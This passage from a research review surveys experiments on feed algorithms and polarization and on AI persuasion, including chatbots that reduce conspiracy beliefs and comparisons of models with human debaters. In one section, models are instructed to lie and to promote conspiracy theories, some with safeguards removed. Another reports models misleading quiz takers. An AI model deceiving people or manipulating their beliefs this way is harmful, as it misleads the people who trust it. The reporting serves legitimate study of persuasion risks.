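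Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds had extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, so re-ranking feeds this much to make them less divisive would barely reduce the time users spend on a platform.

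An effect of 0.027 SD does not contradict the null results from Meta, because experiments with a margin of error of about 0.03 SD could easily have missed it. Both sets of results are consistent with feed changes of this sort moving affective polarization by at most a few hundredths of an SD.

Both teams translate their effects into years of rising polarization. Stray and colleagues divide their 1.5-degree effect by an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year to get about two and a half years. The arithmetic is right, but the effect is a single drop, and nothing in the trial suggests that it would recur each year the new ranking stayed in place. Their months-long trial on three platforms produced a smaller change in degrees than Piccardi and colleagues had found in a week on one. The two trials differ too much for a strict comparison; the longer one, for instance, could not alter feeds on phones,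 where people do most of their scrolling. Even so, if a feed's effect grew steadily with time, the longer trial should have found a much larger effect. This counts somewhat against Cunningham's suggestion that short experiments greatly understate the total effect, at least as far as his argument depends on duration.

Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because friends, politicians and journalists would adapt to it. Neither their trial nor the Meta experiments could test this.

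### Leaving the platform, or changing its news

A more drastic 2018 experiment had people leave Facebook for a month. Gauthier and colleagues cite it as evidence that deactivation reduces political polarization. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) reports that on the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between the parties fell by 2.09 degrees, which was not statistically significant. The two descriptions can both be accurate, because a single question is a noisier measure than an index of several.

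The Meta project included a much larger deactivation experiment, in which about 19,900 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users agreed to stop using the platforms before the 2020 election. Roughly a quarter stayed off for six weeks and the rest, the control group, for one week, according to *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported that six weeks away had little or no effect on political views, negative opinions of the other party or beliefs about election fraud. The longer break did reduce political participation, mostly online. People who left Facebook also knew less about general news and may have believed less misinformation.

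People who left Facebook reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Matthew Gentzkow, who co-led the study, said the result should be taken "with a grain of salt", but that an effect of that size, if real, could decide a close election (PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*).

Gauthier and colleagues see this as support for their mechanism. Deactivation removes everything, including the accounts people began following through the algorithm, so it should have political effects that switching off the algorithm does not. The direction of the Trump result fits, since their own experiment found that X's algorithm made opinions more conservative. But the Trump estimate was not significant, and it came from a different platform with a different owner. The better-supported finding from 2020 is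 that opinions barely changed when people stopped using Facebook altogether. Deactivation removes reliable news as well as hostile posts, so any effects of losing each may partly cancel out.

In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American Facebook users. He offered some of them subscriptions to up to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and Slate, and others subscriptions to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and *The Washington Times*. He did not pay anyone to subscribe, and about half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. Facebook's own algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

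The effect on the feed was large. Levy compared the political slant of news in the feeds of people offered liberal outlets and people offered conservative ones. The gap was 36% of the normal difference between liberals and conservatives. For the news sites people visited, it was 14%. People offered outlets from the other side of politics visited those outlets' websites 79% more often in the next two weeks, but this was only about 1.3 more visits, on a base of 1.7.

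About two months after the offer, 17,635 people answered a final survey. Their opinions on issues and politicians had not moved. The difference between the liberal and conservative groups was 0.005 SD, and the confidence interval ruled out anything larger than 0.8% of the normal gap between liberals and conservatives. Their feelings about the parties had moved a little. Affective polarization was 0.03 SD lower among people offered outlets from the other side than among people offered outlets from their own. Levy estimates an effect of 0.06 SD for those who actually subscribed. (He avoids relying on the control group, because more of its members completed the final survey.)

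In Levy's experiment, feelings about the other party changed but opinions did not, the reverse of the result on X. Levy attributes this to people learning some of the other side's arguments, which made its supporters easier to understand without making the arguments persuasive. The largest change was in whether people found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view. X's algorithm showed people more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations, and those whose opinions changed were mostly already open to its conservative posts. News from the other side may reduce hostility towards it, while advocacy from one's own side strengthens opinions, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in platform, year and much else.

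Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm weakened the treatment. Over two weeks, people offered outlets from their own side saw 64 additional posts from those outlets, while people offered outlets from the other side saw 31. Some of this gap arose because fewer people subscribed to outlets they disagreed with, but the largest cause was that the algorithm showed fewer of those outlets' posts even to people who had subscribed.

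### What lasted after the experiments

Hardly any of these experiments tested whether a shift in opinion lasted, which requires researchers to end the treatment, wait and ask again.

Gauthier and colleagues measured the 0.12 SD effect while participants were still seeing the algorithmic feed, since payment depended on staying on the assigned feed until the final survey was complete. Stray and colleagues ran their last survey in the week before the presidential inauguration on 20 January 2025, when the alternative rankings were still operating. Their trial offers some evidence that an effect can last through months of continuous treatment, but none about what happens when treatment stops. The 2020 deactivation study covered six weeks, and PsyPost lists its short duration as a limitation.

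Piccardi and colleagues measured attitudes only one day after the treatment ended, and the change in warmth towards the other party was still there. In short surveys inside the feed during the trial, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry on a 0–100 scale, and people who saw more were about 5 points angrier. The researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the next-day survey. That survey asked a different question, how often people had felt each emotion over the past week, but the researchers think the emotional effects were probably short-lived. They say they did not test whether the effect on party feeling lasts.

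Levy's experiment comes closest to a long follow-up, because the researcher intervened only once, when offering people the subscriptions. Few people cancelled their new subscriptions in the first two weeks, and the average number to outlets from the other side fell from 1.51 to 1.42. The effect on the slant of the news sites people visited declined over six weeks but remained detectable for at least twelve, among the shrinking group who kept the browser extension. The small effect on feelings about the parties was present at two months, but subscribers had been receiving posts from the new outlets the whole time, so this result doesn't show whether the change would last once the posts stopped.

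The firmest evidence of lasting change therefore concerns the accounts people followed on X and the outlets they subscribed to on Facebook. These can keep supplying political messages long after the original nudge, so a lasting effect on opinion wouldn't require people to remember any particular message. That effect might last for years, or it might fade as people stop noticing the new accounts. These experiments don't show which happens, and none provides a persistence figure like those researchers can calculate for a ten-minute conversation.

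A further stage of the X experiment could have tested whether the shifts in opinion lasted. The researchers would have needed to move some of the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed back to the chronological one, and survey them again a month or two later. Removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of that group would then have distinguished opinions that last on their own from opinions that last because the same activists keep appearing in the feed.

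## How much does talking to a model reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured whether a conversation of about eight minutes had a lasting effect on belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence, so they are a demanding test of persuasion. Hardly any of the feed experiments measured whether their effects lasted.

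### The 2024 experiments

The participants were American adults who take online surveys for money. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one sentence. The person rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true").
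3. The treatment group had a three-round conversation with the model, which had instructions to argue against the theory. It also had the person's stated evidence and rating, so it could answer their particular reasons. The control group talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.
4. Everyone rated the sentence again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers analysed only participants who initially rated their belief in their conspiracy theory at 50 or higher.

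In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 scale points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). In a supplementary experiment on a survey panel whose members tend to pay less attention, the difference was 11.0 points (5.9 to 16.1).

The researchers also report these three effects as 1.15, 0.79 and 0.53 SD. These are far larger than the few hundredths of an SD in the feed experiments, but recruiting only believers inflates them somewhat by narrowing the spread of belief scores. The first figure implies an SD of about 15. With an SD of 25, the first two effects would be 0.67 and 0.49 SD.

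Older methods reduce conspiracy beliefs less than talking to a model does. Costello and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.16 SD across 273 estimates, and Dolan (2026) also describes modest reductions in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because much of that research tried to prevent conspiracy beliefs or tested people who may never have held them.

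### What a 20% reduction means

The paper's main result is that the conversations reduced belief by about 20% relative to where people started. With a 20% drop, someone who starts at 80 loses 16 scale points and finishes at 64, roughly halfway between "uncertain" and "probably true". The figure does not mean that 20% of believers gave up their theory.

In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who talked to the model about their theory finished below 50, the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) describes about one in four participants as having "disavowed" the theory, but that word is too strong for someone whose belief fell from 60 to 45.

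The effect was smaller among the most committed believers. It was 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4) for people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4) for the tenth of participants who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories in general. Belief also fell for politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for those about fraud in the 2020 election and by 11.8 for those about COVID-19.

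The model's arguments seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a sample of conversations and found 127 true and one misleading. A few participants (1.2%) named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The conversations did not significantly reduce belief in these conspiracies, but the interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the result is weak evidence that the model persuades people only of the truth.

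### Two months later

Costello and colleagues surveyed the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable change in belief since the end of the conversation at either point. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 scale points (−2.2 to 2.3). Nearly all of the effect therefore lasted, and the interval is consistent with at most about a seventh of it having faded. The researchers did not follow up the second experiment, so the two-month result comes from one sample.

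By two months, 32% of the treatment group and 31% of the control group had dropped out. Those who left the treatment group had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed, but their beliefs may have rebounded more afterwards. The researchers tested this by assuming that everyone missing had returned to their original rating, and still found an effect of 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). However, they give the share missing as 14%, well below the two-month dropout. Applying the same pessimistic assumption to 32% of people leaves an effect of roughly 0.68 × 16.8 = 11.4 points, or two-thirds of the original.

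The conversations also weakened belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that participants had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, since some ratings selected for being high will be lower by chance when researchers ask again. At two months, the treatment group's belief in these other theories was still 5.3 points lower relative to the control group (2.3 to 8.4).

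The evidence on behaviour is thinner. People in the treatment group said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory (0.39 SD) and to ignore or argue with its believers (0.42 SD). They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it. The researchers also asked people to sign petitions that GPT-4 Turbo had written to oppose their theory, but discarded this measure because only about half of the petitions they checked did oppose it. For example, one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens received a petition demanding more openness about aliens.

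### Problems with the published data

*Science* later attached a warning to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the screening rules in the manuscript did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Some of the inconsistency is visible in the authors' version of the paper, where the abstract gives 2,190 believers but the two samples in the methods section (774 and 1,553) add up to 2,327.

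In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to their public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people, of whom 2,044 in total rated their belief before and after the conversation. The researchers still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The detailed estimates above come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

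Replication by other researchers gives more reason to trust the results than a corrected spreadsheet does. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Which part of the conversation matters?

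A conversation with a chatbot can provide facts, politeness, attention and perhaps the impression that a machine is neutral. To separate the effects of features like these, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. Most of the changes made little difference to how much belief fell. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, including several authors of the earlier paper, summarises the result as showing that the factual content of the model's replies is the main cause.

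Rabb and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and assigned them to one of three groups. One group talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the theory. A second talked to it about working from home. The third read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments. The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points relative to the working-from-home group (10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points relative to the statement group (6.4 to 12.1). So the statement alone lowered belief by about 4 points, and the arguments, or something else in the conversation, accounted for the rest.

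This third group also helps address demand effects, because its members could easily tell which answer the researchers would prefer, yet their ratings moved much less. The comparison doesn't remove the problem completely, since a person who has just spent several minutes arguing may feel more pressure to concede something.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that a model could counter conspiracy theories even when they were too new for it to draw on decades of published rebuttals, as it can with old ones. Researchers tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 789 participants (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*), and again soon after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The model was instructed to question people's reasoning and to admit when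 too little information was available. Conversations may therefore help through sound reasoning about what nobody knows yet, as well as through facts.

Two teams disagree about whether it matters who people think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, though all of them were talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The label made no detectable difference. Belief fell by about 10 points among the 506 people who discussed a conspiracy theory, and by about 5 among the 449 who discussed some other poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

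*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the original paper, studied theories about COVID-19. Relative to a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points (5.4 to 10.4) when people thought they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points (10.5 to 17.1) when they thought they were talking to a person. The share who dropped below the midpoint was 12% in the first group and 18% in the second, compared with under 1% in the control group. The researchers had expected the AI label to increase the effect, because people might feel less defensive with a machine.

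Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. But they excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, and kept only about 180. These sceptics may have been harder to persuade. If none of them had changed their minds, including them would have cut the human-label effect to about 9 points and removed most of the gap. Both teams agree that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing that the speaker is a machine.

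### Antisemitic theories and a lower persistence figure

Rabb and colleagues' result is close to the original 12.3 and 16.8 points, even though antisemitic theories are centuries old and often tied to prejudice. The debunking conversations did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall, but among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, warmth rose by 7.3 points on a 0–100 scale relative to the control group (3.5 to 11.2).

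The effect faded more than it did in 2024. Of the 1,224 participants, 896 returned after about five weeks, and the researchers estimate that 49% of the effect on belief remained. Yet the treatment group's average belief had risen only slightly, from 67.4 just after the conversation to 70.3 at the follow-up. It was 82.3 before the conversation, so 12.0 points of the original 14.9-point drop (80%) remained.

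The two percentages differ because belief in the control group also fell over the same weeks. Rabb and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, since they had selected participants for high belief. If 49% of the 13.1-point gap between the groups survived, the gap at five weeks was about 6.4 points. The treatment group was then 12.0 points below its starting level, so the control group would have fallen by 5 to 6 points without hearing any arguments. The 49% is a better measure of the conversation's remaining effect than the 80%, which compares people's beliefs with their own starting levels.

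### When the model argues for the conspiracy

In all these experiments, the model argued for the better-supported side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each choose a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. In most versions, they allowed the model to lie. The table shows the average change in belief, in scale points.

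| Model and instructions | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the effects of promoting a theory and debunking it do not differ significantly in size. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary GPT-4o tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants also rated the arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against. However, debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

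These experiments had no control group without persuasion, because earlier control groups had barely changed. Their effects in SDs are hard to compare with those of other studies, because people who are all unsure give similar ratings, and a smaller spread makes the same fall in points larger in SDs. The 12.1-point fall in the first row is 1.06 SD, while the 12.3-point fall in the 2024 paper was only 0.79 SD.

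Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its success in promoting conspiracies by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. It failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did promote a theory, it could still raise belief by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, mostly refused to promote theories even when allowed to lie, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

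After the final rating, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction.

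Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than reversed the increase in belief, and people did finish below their starting level. Random assignment also allows a comparison with people who heard only the case against their theory, who finished 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting level in the same two experiments. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction finished about 6 and 10 points higher than they might have after debunking alone. Some of the false persuasion may have persisted, or a conversation that rebuts specific claims may reduce belief less than one that argues against the whole theory.

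People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Models that argued for the theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

### Objections and replies

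Psychologists including Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton explain conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as a desire for control or certainty. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024) states the objection that, on this view, information is not enough. A person who gives up one theory still has the need and may find another theory to satisfy it.

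Costello and colleagues reply that many committed believers changed their minds when they met good counterevidence, although the model mostly offered facts and made little attempt to meet psychological needs. Their spillover result better addresses the worry that people would replace one theory with another. Belief in the other 15 theories should then have risen, but it fell for at least two months. However, they measured belief in a fixed list of theories and did not measure the needs themselves. The effect was also weakest among people for whom the theory mattered most, as we would expect if such beliefs meet psychological needs. The researchers accept that needs may still help explain why people adopt and keep such beliefs.

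The reversal experiments complicate the optimistic reading. They support the idea that people respond to apparent evidence, since a model can raise or lower their belief by supplying it. But they also suggest that people are poor at telling real evidence from invented evidence during a conversation.

The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to a paid survey, passed a writing test and stayed for the conversation. Costello and colleagues admit that many entrenched believers would never choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and that they did not test people active in conspiracy groups. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI, and people can lose that trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, making a model seem politically biased lowered people's ratings of its persuasiveness by 0.31 SD and their willingness to let AI challenge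 their opinions again by 0.20 SD. Replications on other survey panels suggest that the result was not peculiar to one panel, but everyone in them had still agreed to take part, whereas a platform can change its recommender without getting its users to agree to a debate.

The two-month persistence may also not carry over to other kinds of persuasion. When a model corrects a false belief, later reading and conversation may well confirm the correction. On political questions, people keep encountering competent arguments for the other side, and the effects of political conversations do fade faster. Costello and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to people thinking the arguments through, which could happen on any subject, but they did not test that explanation separately. The most informative test would be to persuade some people of a conspiracy theory and others against it, then compare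 their beliefs two months later. For good ethical reasons, the researchers who persuaded people of conspiracies corrected them within minutes, so nobody knows how long those false beliefs would have lasted.

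## Does a model persuade better than a person, and does personal data help?

The conspiracy experiments mostly compared a persuasive conversation with a neutral one, so they don't show whether a person making the same case would have been as persuasive. Other researchers have compared people and models in the same role.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, then learned which side they had to argue, regardless of their own view. They had four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. The researchers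 counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion.

In half of the 600 debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments. They also sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people tended to feel about them. The two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three groups of topics made 12 conditions of 50 debates each.

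The table compares each type of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data did reliably better than the human. On the topics people felt most strongly about, its advantage was not statistically significant (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%).

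### What the 81% figure means

EPFL, the Swiss university where Salvi worked, publicised an earlier version of the study, which had 820 participants and reported 81.7% higher odds. EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion* quotes Robert West, one of the researchers, on his surprise at "the 82% number". Without the words "higher odds", the figure is easy to misread as "81% more persuasive" or as the share of people who changed their minds.

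The 81.2% figure is a relative increase in odds. If 30% of the people who debate a human finish above the midpoint of the scale, on their opponent's side, their odds of doing so are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.43 × 1.812 = 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. About 44% of the people who debate GPT-4 with personal data would therefore finish on its side, 14 percentage points more than with a human opponent. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 35% and 53%. If only 10% of people finished on a human opponent's side, the same odds ratio would raise the share to about 17%.

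Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure comes from the same odds ratio (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). It compares one person who debated GPT-4 with another who debated a human, and leaves out ties, where both opponents were equally persuasive. It is not the share of participants that GPT-4 persuaded. Ties can be common on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 pairs were ties, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21.

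A simpler analysis in the same paper found that people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent's side than people who debated a human (0.12 to 0.60). On a 0–100 scale, that would be 9 points (3 to 15). But people in the other three conditions tended to move away from their opponent's side, perhaps because arguing for a side makes it more convincing. So part of the 9-point gap comes from people moving away from human opponents, and people moved less than 9 points towards GPT-4's side.

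The researchers measured opinions only in a survey straight after the debate, so the study has no persistence figure.

### How much did the personal data matter?

The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was barely significant (p = 0.04), and each version debated only 150 people. Significant effects in studies this small are often overestimated. In a much larger set of political conversations, the estimated gain from personalization was less than half a scale point.

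How the data helped is also unclear. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4, and suggest that personal data changed which issues it raised. GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing arguments to suit the listener may matter more when a model has room for only a couple than when it can write several paragraphs and cover them all. This is only a guess, but it could explain why the larger study found so little.

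Human opponents did no better with the personal data than without it, but they had only a few minutes to both read and use it, so the result doesn't show that people are bad at tailoring arguments. They also often had to defend positions they didn't hold. When the researchers kept only opponents arguing for their real view, GPT-4 with personal data still had the advantage, but the interval was very wide (+6.2% to +367.3%).

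### Paying people to persuade

Salvi's participants earned the same amount whether or not they persuaded anyone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, rewarded human persuaders for success. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and could earn money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a human or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

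People chose an answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). Claude's lead was 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 points for wrong ones.

These rates include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so a comparison with people who took the quiz alone, whose accuracy was 70.2%, is more informative. Honest advice from Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, and honest advice from a human raised it by 7.8. Misleading advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by misleading advice from a human.

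Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the humans, but its lead shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline occurred mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After people had confidently resisted one of its false arguments, they followed its advice less often (60.5% vs. 72.6%). Resisting a human's false argument made no such difference. People may learn to discount a model they have caught misleading them, at least when they know the subject well enough to notice. A model's influence therefore may not grow steadily over repeated conversations.

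In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over humans (62.6% against 59.3%), although it did better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or to DeepSeek. The paper's original title was *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The revised title adds "When", a qualification that fits the results better.

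Liu and colleagues did not check whether people still believed the answers later. People are also easy to persuade on quiz questions, since few have strong feelings about trivia.

### A meta-analysis that found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined studies that compared models with people. Their search of papers released up to 22 May 2025 found 112 distinct records. They kept only studies that compared the two directly, used separate groups of participants or messages, measured some form of persuasiveness and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect. Seven studies qualified, including Salvi's debates and the Claude quiz experiment, with 12 estimates and 17,422 participants in total.

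Models and people were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 SD in favour of models (confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). But about 76% of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (the I² statistic), so models may be more persuasive in some settings and people in others.

The average is also weak evidence about how well current models persuade in conversation. Five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations old, and seven came from static messages. Two measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds.

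Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, subject and format. None of these had a significant effect when tested separately. When they tested all three together, the models' advantage over people was 0.49 SD larger in conversations than in static messages. I would not put much weight on that estimate. They warn that the analysis, which estimated six numbers from 12 results, may be overfitted, meaning that it may have matched chance patterns in a small dataset. Its coefficients also imply a slight human advantage in the quiz experiment (0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065 SD), although Claude was more persuasive than people in that experiment.

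### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

The human persuaders in Salvi's and Liu's experiments were ordinary survey participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger persuaders for the four experiments in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a 0–100 scale. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini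 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by providing information.

The table shows, in scale points, how far each group of humans moved people relative to the control group and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
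| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 survey workers who competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

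Skill matters, since the coached debaters had about twice the effect of random survey workers. But the AI beat every group, and none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. The researchers' method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three estimates were higher than the AI's by a nominally significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

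### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the gap, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 51 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 scale points, −1.7 to 1.6).

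The limits cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The groups of humans and versions of the AI that made more claims also tended to persuade more, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' total by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies fewer than five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the limited AI with its 12. Each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive, while the unrestricted AI won by making so many.

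Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in length, with Claude writing about 70 words per question and humans 14. When they accounted for other features of Claude's writing, its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" significantly explained its advantage, but length did not. That analysis is correlational. The test with the slowed AI is better evidence because the researchers assigned the limits at random, but it changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Salvi's result without personal data is consistent with that test, because GPT-4 had to be brief and had no reliable lead.

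Because volume matters, the comparison with professionals calls for caution. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, and the platform prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, where they can say more and build some rapport. In the experiments, AI beat experts at persuading strangers through typed arguments, but the gap could be smaller in speech.

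### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. A control group again discussed a neutral topic. Everyone could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

In the first version of the preprint, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4p relative to the control group (0p to 12.8p) and Claude raised it by 17.2p (11.3p to 23.1p), a difference of 10.8p. The revised version gives a difference of 14.7p. The claim that AI was "nearly 3x" as effective comes from dividing 17.2 by 6.4. That ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been close to zero or about twice the estimate, so the difference in pence is a safer figure.

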